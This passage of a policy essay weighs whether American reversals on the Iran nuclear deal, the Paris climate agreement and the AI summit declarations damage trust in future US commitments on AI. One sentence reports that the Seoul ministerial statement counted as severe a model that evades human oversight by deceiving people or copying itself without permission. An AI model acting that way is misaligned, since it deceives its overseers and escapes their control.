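*The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy* (Myrick 2022) reports a survey of about 2,000 British adults in October 2018, five months after Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal. One group read nothing about American politics. Another read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree on policy, and a third read that they increasingly dislike one another. Everyone then rated six statements about the United States on a seven-point scale. Reading about mutual dislike had no statistically significant effect on any answer. The table shows the effect of reading about policy disagreement. Myrick reversed the scores for negative statements, so a higher number is always more favorable to the United States.

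| Statement | Average score of those who read nothing | Change among those who read about policy disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| The US would come to my country's aid | 4.75 | −0.13 |
| The US no longer maintains its commitments | 3.24 | −0.03 |
| My country should partner with the US in future agreements | 4.33 | −0.18* |
| The US will not be a reliable future partner | 3.85 | −0.22* |
| I trust the US to do what is right | 3.29 | −0.20* |
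| We should not look to the US for leadership | 3.10 | −0.17 |

*\* Statistically significant at the 5 percent level.*

Myrick concludes that polarization makes allies warier of new agreements but does not reduce their confidence in existing ones. Wariness of new agreements would do more damage in a field like AI, where most agreements have yet to be made. But the effects are small. Respondents who had read about policy disagreement were 7 percentage points more likely to disagree that the United States would be a reliable partner. The evidence for a contrast between old and new commitments is also weak. The fall of 0.13 on military aid is close to the fall of 0.18 on future partnership, and the margin of error on each is nearly 0.2, so the survey does not show that they differ. The low scores among respondents who read nothing are at least as striking, since most of them already believed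 that the United States no longer kept its commitments.

Officials rather than voters negotiate treaties, and the article leaves open how officials would react. Myrick's earlier account of the project, in *Featured Graduate Student Research*, mentions a second experiment, on 150 members of the British Parliament, and reports that it also lowered opinions of American foreign policy.

Later work suggests that polarization may weaken trust in existing commitments too. Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025) ran a survey experiment in several countries on whether people believe in American nuclear protection, a long-standing promise to US allies. They found little sign that respondents judged the United States by which party was in power. According to PRC Prague's *New cross-national survey data*, a 2026 notice of the published article, polarization among the American public reduced trust whichever party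 held the White House or Congress. If that is right, electing a friendlier president will restore less confidence than McGillivray and Smith's theory of leader-specific punishment implies.

### Whether a broken promise is held against a state

A poor opinion in a survey matters only if governments act on it, and political scientists disagree about whether they do. Their dispute began over a state's reputation for resolve, or willingness to fight, so it applies only by analogy to whether a state keeps its agreements.

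Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), a study of crises among the European powers before the First World War, argues that people attribute conduct they dislike to the other side's character and conduct they welcome to its circumstances. Governments therefore give an ally no credit for standing firm and assume that an adversary that backs down had no choice. Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) examines how leaders judged threats in the crises that led to the Second World War, over Berlin from 1958 to 1961, and over Cuba in 1962. It finds that they looked at the power and interests of the state making the threat, not at whether it had carried out earlier ones. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev let his deadlines over Berlin pass, yet Western officials took Soviet threats more seriously as Soviet power grew.

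If Press is right, a partner would judge an American promise on AI by what the United States now stands to gain from keeping it, and past reversals would hardly matter. Mercer's theory implies that breaking a promise would lose more trust than restoring it would regain. Partners would dislike the breach and so blame it on American character, but if a later president restored the promise, they would welcome that and so attribute it to circumstances.

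In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo answered the skeptics by arguing that crises are the wrong place to look for the effects of reputation, because other states often do not challenge a state known for resolve. They also objected to treating reputation and interests as rival explanations, since governments learn about a state's interests partly from its past actions. In their statistical analysis, they found that a state's past conduct was closely connected to whether others later started disputes with it, even in circumstances unlike the original ones.

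In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018), Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth used two survey experiments, one abstract and one about a conflict between the United States and Iran, to test whether reputations belong to countries or to their leaders. Both country and leader acquired reputations, but the country's was larger. The leader's reputation mattered more when the leader had more control over the decision. A new president should therefore restore more trust in promises that presidents control alone, which include most of those on AI, though the country's record would still affect how far other states trust them.

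Research on agreements themselves mostly suggests that reputation matters, within limits. LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, argue that states learn from a broken alliance only if it helps them distinguish reliable states from unreliable ones, so they learn nothing from a breach that any government would have committed in the same position. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* finds that states with unreliable allies hedge by signing more alliances with others, so distrust may lead them to add partners rather than break with existing ones.

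Schmidt studied all treaties registered with the United Nations and found that after a state withdraws from a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. Withdrawal is public, so if it damaged a state's general reputation, countries outside the treaty should react as well. Schmidt attributes the difference between members and outsiders to experience, since the members are the ones who lost something. But members may also want different things from the departing state than outsiders do, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference to experience. On this evidence, a country that abandons an AI agreement would mainly damage its relations with the other signatories.

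Evidence can separate the two views only when a state's record and its present interests support different predictions about whether it will keep its promises. This happens when a new president tries to restore a promise that a predecessor broke. If Press is right, partners should bargain with the new government as if the breach had never happened, allowing only for what they can forecast about the next election. If past conduct matters in itself, they should ask more of the United States, such as concessions in advance, than of another country with similar interests and equally uncertain elections. Private records of how officials reached their decisions would be better evidence than public complaints, because negotiators gain by recalling a betrayal whether or not it affects their own judgment.

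### The Iran nuclear deal

The United States made, broke and tried to restore a major promise within seven years. On July 14, 2015, Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran promised to run fewer of the centrifuges that enrich uranium and to enrich it to no more than 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent typical of weapons. It also accepted closer inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the other parties lifted sanctions related to the nuclear program.

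The State Department told Congress that the Iran deal was a set of political commitments, not a treaty or an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal, but the United States did not accept that this obliged it to stay. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, describe nonbinding agreements as increasingly overshadowing both treaties and executive agreements.

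The Obama administration had little choice but to make the Iran deal without a treaty. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to advance a resolution against the deal and 42 voted to block it. Those 42 votes were enough to save the deal but 25 short of the 67 needed to approve a treaty. Myrick recounts that the White House had at first expected support from moderate Republicans, but the approach of the 2016 presidential primary gave them reasons to oppose the talks. Senator Tom Cotton warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that a later Republican president could easily reverse whatever they agreed with Obama, but Iran still made the deal.

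Trump announced on May 8, 2018 that the US was leaving the Iran deal, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran to be within the deal's limits. The deal had no notice period for leaving, and the only delay was the 90 to 180 days the Treasury gave companies to wind up their business in Iran.

Under the deal, Iran had shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad, dismantled thousands of centrifuges and disabled the core of a reactor, while the United States had lifted sanctions that a president could restore by order. The European parties wanted to preserve the deal but could not replace what Iran lost, because American sanctions also threatened foreign companies that did business there. The French oil company Total abandoned a large gas project. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then exceeded them step by step, reaching 60 percent enrichment in April 2021. Myrick quotes Wendy Sherman,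 one of the deal's American negotiators, predicting that the US exit would give other countries "less reason to trust Washington on future deals".

### The guarantee that Washington could not give

Talks on restoring the deal opened in Vienna in April 2021, under Joe Biden. Iran at first asked for a legal guarantee that the United States would not leave again. By February 2022 its foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, was suggesting that Congress could at least issue a political statement of support. Negotiators also discussed practical protections that would discourage another American exit or limit the harm from one, but all three approaches had weaknesses.

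| Possible guarantee | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Treaty | Needed 67 votes in the Senate, and a later president could still claim the power to withdraw |
| Act of Congress limiting new sanctions | Needed 60 senators in practice, and a later Congress could repeal it |
| Pledge by Biden | Could not bind the president who took office in January 2025 |
| Statement of support from Congress | No legal force, and little prospect of passing |
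| Advanced centrifuges kept in storage in Iran | Would let Iran resume enrichment sooner, which the United States wanted to prevent |
| Grace period for foreign companies after an American exit | A later president could cancel it |

Storing the centrifuges came closest to a penalty that can bind a later US administration, because Iran could have responded quickly to another US exit without relying on an American court or legislature. But that guarantee for Iran also made the deal less valuable to Washington.

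Iran had good reason to press the point. If it saw an even chance of permanent reversal at each new term, as in the earlier example, sanctions relief promised with three years of Biden's term left would be worth about 4.6 years of benefit, compared with 10 if it were certain to last. Even that estimate is too high, because most of the benefit depended on foreign companies, which would not invest while sanctions were lifted if they expected them to return.

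Iran's demand looks like evidence that reputation matters. Biden wanted to restore the deal, yet Iran asked for protection it had done without in 2015, even though Cotton had already described the danger then. Press's view can also explain the demand. By 2021 Republican opposition had hardened, so Iran could expect trouble after the 2024 election without giving any weight to the 2018 exit itself. Because the exit both harmed Iran and showed how a Republican president was likely to act, this case alone cannot settle the dispute.

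The missing guarantee was only one of several reasons the talks failed. Iran elected a new president, Ebrahim Raisi, in June 2021, and negotiations stopped for more than five months. In March 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia delayed them by demanding that the new Western sanctions against it not affect its trade with Iran. Iran wanted the United States to remove the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of its armed forces, from a list of terrorist organizations, and Biden refused. Iran also wanted the IAEA to close an investigation into traces of uranium at undeclared sites. That dispute was still unresolved in September 2022, when Britain, France and Germany said publicly that they doubted Iran intended to conclude a deal. Iran's crackdown on mass protests that autumn and its supply of drones to Russia then made an agreement politically harder for the West.

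Iran's position had also changed. It was selling oil to China despite the sanctions, so relief was worth less to it, and its scientists had gained knowledge of advanced centrifuges that no agreement could take away. Iran first sought a legal guarantee and later weaker ones, which suggests that it might have accepted an imperfect assurance if the other disputes had been settled in its favor. The evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that the 2018 exit made a new deal harder to reach and used up time in which the two sides might have agreed on one.

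### From broken deal to war

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, two days before Iran and the second Trump administration were due to hold their next round of talks. The United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran shut IAEA inspectors out of them. Three months later, Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the 2015 arrangements to restore UN sanctions. A wider war followed. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) dates the joint American and Israeli attack to February 28, 2026, the ceasefire to April 8, and a memorandum ending the war to June 18. The memorandum gave the United States and Iran 60 days to agree on the nuclear program and the lifting of sanctions, but the period ended on August 17 without a deal.

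American policy then shifted within days. Salem (2026) reported on November 9 that the two countries were negotiating (*US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). On November 12, Trump said the United States did not need a deal and told Vice President JD Vance, who had proposed direct talks to Iran, to focus on crime and corruption at home. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), the IAEA still cannot inspect the tunnels at Isfahan where it believes Iran keeps uranium enriched to 60 percent, and has seen regular traffic at their entrance.

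No one can know whether the 2015 deal would have prevented all this if the United States had stayed, and Myrick hesitates to draw a direct line from the exit to the war. The bombing has also made Iran's distrust harder to interpret, because a government that has been at war with the United States has reason to be suspicious regardless of what happened in 2018. In December 2026 its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran did not trust the United States. He said Washington could earn that trust either by meeting Iran's seven demands or by taking confidence-building steps that would allow technical talks on them to begin. Xinhua also reported him as saying that Iran would negotiate if it saw sincere intent or judged talks to be in its own interest. The demand for American steps in advance is consistent with the view that past conduct matters, although Press would predict Iran's willingness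 to talk whenever doing so serves its interests.

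## The Paris climate agreement: two American exits and how others responded

The United States never returned to the Iran deal, but it did rejoin the Paris climate agreement, then left again. Nearly 200 governments adopted the agreement on December 12, 2015, aiming to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels. Each member writes its own plan for cutting emissions, called a nationally determined contribution, and is supposed to make it more ambitious every five years.

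### An agreement designed to avoid the Senate

American politics shaped that design. In 1997 the Senate unanimously passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution, which opposed any climate agreement that hurt the US economy or placed no substantial obligations on large developing countries. The Obama administration therefore wanted an agreement that would not need the Senate's consent, according to Sælen, Hovi and colleagues in *How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement*. It got one whose main binding duties are procedural. Members must submit pledges and report on them, but international law does not oblige them to meet their targets. On the last day of the talks, American negotiators had "shall" changed to "should" in a clause on rich countries' targets, because a binding target would probably have sent the agreement to the Senate. Obama then joined by executive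 agreement. He could present Paris as an extension of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty the Senate had approved without opposition in 1992.

The United States joined the Paris agreement without a Senate vote, so a later president could leave without a vote too. But if joining had required the Senate's approval, the United States would probably have stayed out, as it did with the Kyoto Protocol, which no president sent to the Senate.

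The agreement's one obstacle to a quick exit is Article 28, which bars a member from giving notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement enters into force for it. The exit takes effect a year after the notice. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), the official notice of the second withdrawal, quotes the article.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 4, 2016 | Paris Agreement enters into force, with the United States as a member |
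| June 1, 2017 | Trump announces that the United States will leave |
| November 4, 2019 | First day on which notice is possible; the United States gives it |
| November 4, 2020 | First exit takes effect, one day after the presidential election |
| January 20, 2021 | Biden signs the document to rejoin |
| February 19, 2021 | The United States is a member again |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump orders a second exit |
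| January 27, 2025 | The United Nations receives notice |
| January 7, 2026 | Trump directs withdrawal from the underlying climate convention |
| January 27, 2026 | Second exit from Paris takes effect |
| February 27, 2026 | The United Nations receives notice of withdrawal from the convention |
| February 27, 2027 | Exit from the convention takes effect |

The three-year bar protected Obama's promise much better than Biden's. The agreement entered into force four days before Trump's first election, so the bar and the notice period together covered nearly all of his first term, and the United States was formally outside the agreement for only 107 days. Climate Strategies, a research network, pointed out at the time that the delay also weakened the short-term signal to others, since nobody could be sure that the withdrawal would go ahead. Biden rejoined on his first day, so the bar had expired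 by February 2024, and only the year's notice remained when Trump returned to office. In the earlier repeated-game example, a promise made late in a term was worth less than one made at the start. A fixed bar on exit can reverse that, because when a president joins late, most of the bar falls in the successor's term.

The one-year notice period also gave partners less protection than it seemed to. The Federal Register's *Putting America First in International Environmental Agreements* (2025), the text of Trump's order, states that the United States would consider its withdrawal from the agreement and all related obligations effective as soon as it gave notice. The United Nations counted the country as a member of the agreement for another year. During that year the United States sent no delegation to the annual climate conference in Brazil, as Scientific American reported, and did not submit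 a mandatory report on its emissions. A notice period helps a partner most if the departing state keeps cooperating until the period ends.

### Leaving the treaty underneath, and getting back in

A presidential memorandum listed the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) among 66 international bodies and treaties that the United States would leave, according to the World Resources Institute's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). No other country has ever left the convention. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) gives February 27, 2027 as the date of the US exit. The convention should have been a sturdier commitment than the Paris agreement, because the Senate had consented to it and the first Trump administration chose to stay in it even while leaving Paris, whose slow exit clause delayed that departure.

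After this second withdrawal, the United States would have to rejoin the convention before returning to Paris, because only members of the convention can join the agreement. Under international law this would be quick, since the convention admits a state 90 days after it deposits the required document and Paris takes another 30. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, calculate that a president who took office in January 2029 could return the United States to both within 120 days.

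American law is less clear. Sue Biniaz and Jean Galbraith argue in Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* that the Senate's 1992 resolution of consent remains in effect unless the Senate repeals it, so a later president could rely on it to rejoin. Nevitt and Patel agree, noting that nothing in the resolution limits it to one unbroken period of membership. Congress could prevent this by passing a law that cancels the consent. A president could also ask for a new Senate vote, seek approval from both houses, or try to join the convention on presidential authority alone.

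Legal scholars disagree about whether rejoining would require a new Senate vote. The law professor Curtis Bradley told E&E News that the sitting Senate would have to vote again. If so, rejoining would need the support of two thirds of the Senate, which no climate treaty is likely to get soon. *Quitting and Rejoining Global Climate Agreements*, from the American environmental group NRDC, says legal scholars agree that a future administration can rejoin, and quotes Galbraith as saying that it needs no second vote. Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, is quoted in Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties* as saying that the law on both leaving and rejoining is unsettled.

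Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, argues that leaving an agreement should require the same degree of congressional participation as joining it. Under that rule, Trump could not have withdrawn from the convention on his own, but no court has adopted the rule.

The dispute matters to other governments because it bears on whether a broken American promise can be restored. In the earlier example, the possibility of restoration raised the value of a promise made at the start of a term by almost a third. In the Paris case, restoration depends on a legal question that the courts may never answer. Even on the more generous reading, the president who rejoined could not stop the next one from leaving.

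Opponents of the agreement want to make the exit last. *We're out of the Paris Agreement—again!*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, points out that Trump implicitly questioned whether joining without the Senate was ever constitutional in his 2025 order, which refers to agreements that the United States has "purported to join". If a later administration or court accepted that argument, a president could no longer rejoin Paris quickly without the Senate, regardless of whether the United States was still in the convention.

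### Whether anyone followed

Finke finds that only the United States has used the Paris Agreement's exit clause. After Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would withdraw, Nicaragua and Syria joined, which for a time made the United States the only country that had rejected the agreement.

Some governments hesitated. Sælen and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that named Turkey, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia as the most likely to defect. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, said in July 2017 that the American decision made Turkish ratification less likely, partly because he doubted that promised money would come. Turkey ratified four years later, after the United States had returned, and hosted the annual climate conference in November 2026. After the second American exit, Indonesia's climate envoy suggested that the agreement might no longer be "relevant" to the country. The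 Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that the envoy's ministry then backed the agreement.

Argentina came closest to following the United States out of the agreement. President Javier Milei's government recalled its negotiators from the climate conference in Baku in November 2024, shortly after Trump's re-election. In The Washington Post's *Argentina President Javier Milei considers exiting Paris agreement with Trump*, the foreign minister, Gerardo Werthein, said the government was re-evaluating its climate strategy but had not decided to leave, and Argentina stayed. When Trump announced the first exit in 2017, Argentina had a different president, and its Foreign Ministry reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to the agreement. The American decision was much the same both times, so Argentina's change probably owes more to Milei's views than to any lesson about American reliability.

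Trade also gave Argentina a reason to stay. The European Union's agreement with Mercosur, the South American trade bloc that includes Argentina, treats membership in Paris as an essential element. Leaving could therefore have put Argentina's trade benefits at risk, while the United States faced no comparable penalty.

Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate describe survey experiments in the United States and Argentina in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Good Authority, 2026). In early January 2025, they randomly told American respondents that experts thought the country would likely leave Paris, that it would likely stay, or that its decision was hard to predict. In Argentina, respondents read about a possible Argentine exit, about the American exit, or only background information. In both countries, people who expected their own government to leave supported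 the agreement less. News of the American exit made Argentines slightly less concerned about climate change, but did not meaningfully change their support for Paris or for international law.

The effect was clearer among Trump's supporters. In a follow-up survey of some of the American respondents after the January 2025 order, support for Paris among Republicans had fallen by 9.3 percentage points. The survey had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard the news, so other events could explain part of the drop. But if the figure is even roughly right, an exit makes a later return harder to defend at home, while doing little to turn foreigners against the agreement.

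### Whether others promised or did less

A government can stay in the agreement and still respond to an American exit, because it chooses its own target. Sælen and colleagues built a computer simulation to estimate how large that response might be. It has 162 actors, with the European Union counted as one. Leaving aside doubts about how accurately the agreement's periodic reviews measure past cuts, each actor sets its pledge by a rule that can be written as

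pledge = w + r × Σ s × (c × promised cuts + delivered cuts)/2.

Here w is what the country would do anyway, and r is its reciprocity, or how far it matches the efforts of others, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers all other countries, and each counts according to s, its share of their combined emissions, and c, its credibility. A country with a credibility of 0.5 gets half credit for what it promises and full credit for what it has delivered.

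Suppose the United States produces 15 percent of the emissions of all members other than a given partner, and promises and delivers a cut of 10 percentage points. If the partner trusts that promise completely and matches 90 percent of the average cut it expects from others (r = 0.9), it adds 1.35 points to its own pledge. Other countries then respond to that increase. If every country had the same r and everyone trusted and kept every pledge, the average pledge would settle at w/(1 − r), where w is the starting level. That is twice the starting level at r = 0.5 and ten times at r = 0.9. An American exit reverses this process, so it does the most damage when r is high, which is also when cooperation would otherwise raise pledges most.

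The simulation compares what happens if the United States never leaves the agreement, is absent for one presidential term, or is absent for two consecutive terms. Because nobody has measured most of the quantities involved, Sælen and colleagues ran it with 1,054,152 combinations of settings. The table shows the conditions needed to keep total emissions within the largest budget they thought consistent with the 2°C goal.

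| | No exit | One term away | Two terms away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within budget, if countries never weaken a pledge | 0.64% | 0.33% | 0.12% |
| Runs within budget, if they may weaken pledges | 0.47% | 0.23% | 0.08% |
| Lowest average reciprocity in any successful run | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Smallest extra cut needed in every country's pledge from 2020, if pledges may weaken | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |

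If the United States is absent for one term, half as many model runs meet the goal, and if it is absent for two, the number falls by about four fifths. Some combinations of settings are far more plausible than others, so these fractions are not probabilities. Nearly all runs miss the goal even if the United States stays in the agreement.

The simulation is lenient about the credibility of a country that keeps reversing its policy. Every actor starts at zero and gains credibility as reviews confirm its cuts. If everyone trusts the reviews, a returning United States that kept its pledge would reach 0.5 after one two-year review and 0.75 after the next. Partners never lower its credibility for having left, or expect it to leave again. The simulation also assumes that the next president returns at once to Obama's level of ambition, and it doesn't model the United States leaving, rejoining and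 leaving again, as it did. On the other hand, it rules out negative reciprocity, in which countries do less when others do more. Many economists expect this response, because a country can enjoy cleaner air and a cooler climate from its neighbors' cuts while making fewer of its own.

Evidence on voters suggests that their support for climate action depends little on what other countries do. In *Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement* (2019), Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer report survey experiments in the United States and China. They told some respondents that other countries were failing to meet their commitments, and found little sign that this reduced support for the agreement. In laboratory experiments, however, on which Sælen and colleagues partly rely, people contribute more to a common fund when others do. The results may differ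 because laboratory players give up their own money, while survey respondents only state an opinion. Neither kind of study covers the officials who set national targets.

If reciprocity is low, an American exit does limited harm abroad, but the agreement is also much less able to make countries raise their pledges in response to one another. In the simulation's more cooperative runs, an exit affects other countries' emissions more than American emissions only from around 2040. The record up to 2026 can therefore be evidence against a sudden collapse, but not against slow damage.

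Other countries' responses to the American exits have been mixed. In September 2020, weeks before the first exit took effect, China promised to become carbon neutral by 2060, and Japan and South Korea made similar promises for 2050 the next month. Brazil and Mexico, however, submitted pledges that allowed more emissions than their earlier ones. Only 13 of 195 members met the February 2025 deadline for submitting 2035 targets. Most of the delay must have had causes other than the second exit, because Trump ordered it only three weeks before the deadline, and the United States had already submitted its own target in December 2024, under Biden.

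China's new target, to cut emissions 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035, was its first for an absolute reduction, though many analysts thought it too small. *Falta de ambición* (Avramow, 2026) reported that Argentina filed its pledge in November 2026, after two years of delay, with a looser limit on emissions. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the American exit would cancel about 0.1°C of the improvement in projected warming, not counting any response from other countries.

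The conference in Turkey ended two days late without adopting its main political text, the Antalya Pact, according to Economía Sustentable's *COP31* (2026). The European Union, Britain, Panama and island states had rejected it in a dispute over fossil fuels. Several of these governments have long wanted faster emissions cuts, so the failure hardly suggests that they lost interest after the United States left. Members still reached decisions on finance, adaptation and support for workers and regions that depend on fossil fuels, according to a UN summary reported in Escobar's *COP31 de Cambio Climático* (2026).

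Researchers disagree about the longer run. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, expects uncertainty over the US commitment to persist for the foreseeable future. Van Coppenolle (2026), in *Once More, With Feeling*, argues that the second exit may leave a more robust and engaged agreement, because a reluctant member can weaken decisions from the inside.

That argument assumes the departing state leaves the others alone. *A New Climate*, published by the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, describes the second Trump administration as moving from passive withdrawal to "active obstruction". In the clearest case, governments were due to adopt a charge on ships' emissions in October 2025, and the United States threatened supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees. They voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Countries that changed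 course under such pressure were responding to American power, so their votes are weak evidence of how far they trusted American promises.

### Money that partners had counted on

Climate finance shows the cost of a reversal more directly, because partners can compare what the United States pledged with what it paid. Obama pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries, and delivered $1 billion, half of it three days before leaving office. Trump withheld the rest. Biden paid another $1 billion and pledged $3 billion more. In 2025 the Trump administration canceled the outstanding $4 billion, and in January 2026 the United States left the fund.

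The fund received a third of the $6 billion that two presidents had promised. Reversals explain only part of the gap, because Biden also failed to get money for the fund from Congress. No successor could undo payments already made, which gave Obama good reason to hurry his last payment.

The 2025 order went well beyond the fund. It told officials to revoke any "purported financial commitment" under the climate convention and canceled the plan through which Biden had raised American climate finance to about $11 billion a year. In March 2025 the United States also left partnerships that were helping South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam move away from coal. South Africa lost $56 million in grants and $1 billion in possible investment, which cut its partners' total pledge from $13.8 billion to $12.8 billion. Most of the pledge remained because several governments had shared it and the American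 part was small.

Private donors filled some smaller gaps. The United States normally pays 22 percent of the UN climate secretariat's budget, which was $96.5 million for 2024 and 2025, and Michael Bloomberg's foundation offered to cover the shortfall, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. The US share is about $21 million over the two years. No foundation can replace $11 billion a year, and European governments were cutting their own aid budgets at the same time.

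### What states and cities did

Within hours of Trump's 2017 announcement, the governors of California, New York and Washington formed the US Climate Alliance to pursue the American target without the federal government. It now has 24 members, which together contain more than half of the country's population. Cities and companies made similar promises. In Duck of Minerva's *Duck Forum on Paris Withdrawal*, a set of 2017 forecasts by political scientists, Jessica Green expected other major emitters to unite behind the agreement and noted that American states and cities were already pressing ahead.

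The governors preserved some policies and kept up contacts with foreign governments, but they could not keep the national promise. According to USC Dornsife, Obama had pledged to cut emissions to 26 to 28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. In 2024, emissions were only about a fifth below that level. Biden later set a target of a 50 to 52 percent cut by 2030, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. The governors had the least control over non-member states, which include large producers of oil, gas and coal.

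The federal government also acted against state climate policies. In April 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state climate laws, and the Justice Department sued four states within weeks. In June, Congress and the president revoked California's permission to set stricter car emissions rules than the rest of the country. Foreign governments could treat state policy as a partial substitute for a federal promise during the first exit, but by the second they had to consider whether federal officials would let the states continue.

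### How far the case carries over to AI

No other country followed the United States out of the Paris agreement, which is the most reassuring part of the climate record but also the part that applies least well to AI. Governments can stay in Paris with little sacrifice, because each sets its own target and can reduce its effort without leaving, as Argentina did. A binding limit on training frontier models would be much harder to keep after the United States had left, because members that stayed would be giving up capabilities while the leading state built them.

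The effect of an American exit also depends on the number of contributors. The United States produces a little over a tenth of the world's emissions, so the other members can still achieve a good deal without it. Frontier AI development is concentrated in the United States and China. In the rule that Sælen and colleagues use, the weight s on American conduct was 0.15 in the example above. In an agreement between only the United States and China, China's weight on American conduct would be 1. The same fully trusted and fulfilled American promise would then add 9 points to China's effort instead of 1.35, and an American exit would remove all 9. Nobody has estimated reciprocity for AI, so these figures show only how much concentration magnifies the response, not how large the response would be.

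*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, also warns against copying climate institutions directly, because AI moves faster, has more immediate competitive effects and involves more diverse actors. The last point is true of AI as a whole, but far fewer actors work at the frontier than in climate policy. The survey finds a more hopeful precedent in the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which succeeded with clear scientific agreement, available substitutes and money for poorer countries. A state asked to forgo a more capable AI model does not yet have a comparable substitute.

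AI also changes faster than the climate. The first American exit lasted 107 days in law and about four years in practice, but later emissions cuts can make up some of the loss because the climate responds slowly. Four years is about seven times the American lead over China in AI. A government that returned to an AI agreement after that long would probably find different AI systems in use, and perhaps a different country in the lead.

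State and local action might work better for AI than it did for climate. Most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters in California, so one state can regulate a much larger share of frontier development than any state can of national emissions. The federal government could still challenge California's rules, as it did state climate laws in 2025.

Climate finance is the closest parallel to what most allies want from the United States on AI. In both cases, other countries plan around something that the United States supplies and a president can cut off. South Africa's losses were limited because other governments had promised most of the money. A country that relies on American companies for frontier models, or on an American agency for early test results, has far fewer alternative suppliers.

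## The AI summits from Bletchley to Paris and New Delhi

The texts from the four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026 are all political declarations. None is as firm as the Paris climate agreement, which has binding reporting rules and a notice period for withdrawal. A government that changes its mind about a summit declaration does not need to withdraw. It can ignore the last text and decline to sign the next one.

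### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to base their policies on it, while "recognising our approaches may differ". They set no deadlines or limits and created no way to check on one another.

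On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU met the leading AI companies without China and went further. According to the chair's summary, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), these governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders test frontier models developed in their countries, both before and after release. They also planned to share the results with other countries where the models would be used, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". This was probably the summit's most valuable promise for allies, because most of the models were American.

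The promise was also verifiable. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four major developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access it needed. Joe Biden was still president, so a change of policy in Washington cannot explain the delay.

The second summit took place in Seoul on May 21 and 22, 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a longer ministerial statement. The United States signed both and China signed neither. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) reproduces both texts. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and said they wanted a network of government institutes to work on the science of AI safety.

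The ministers were more specific, counting a risk as severe if a model could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to set the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France.

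That plan is the easiest of the governments' promises to test because it had a date. The statement from the French summit does not mention thresholds. Donald Trump's return cannot be the main reason the proposals were missing, because Biden was president for all but three weeks of the nearly nine months between the two summits. Officials elsewhere may, however, have expected less of Washington after the November 2024 election.

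### Two refusals in Paris

France and India co-chaired the third summit, in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), as the French presidency released it on the day, lists 57 states as signatories (Estonia appears twice), along with international organizations and private bodies. The Wire, an Indian news site, put the number of countries at 61, including China. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Every other government that had signed the Seoul leaders' declaration also signed in Paris, so at most one ally, Britain, followed the United States in refusing.

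The signatories prioritized wider access to AI, open and ethical systems, fair markets, jobs and the environment. They announced a platform for public-interest AI projects and an observatory with the International Energy Agency to track AI's energy use. Anyone can check whether these exist, but neither has much to do with dangerous models. On safety, the signatories praised the work of Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity".

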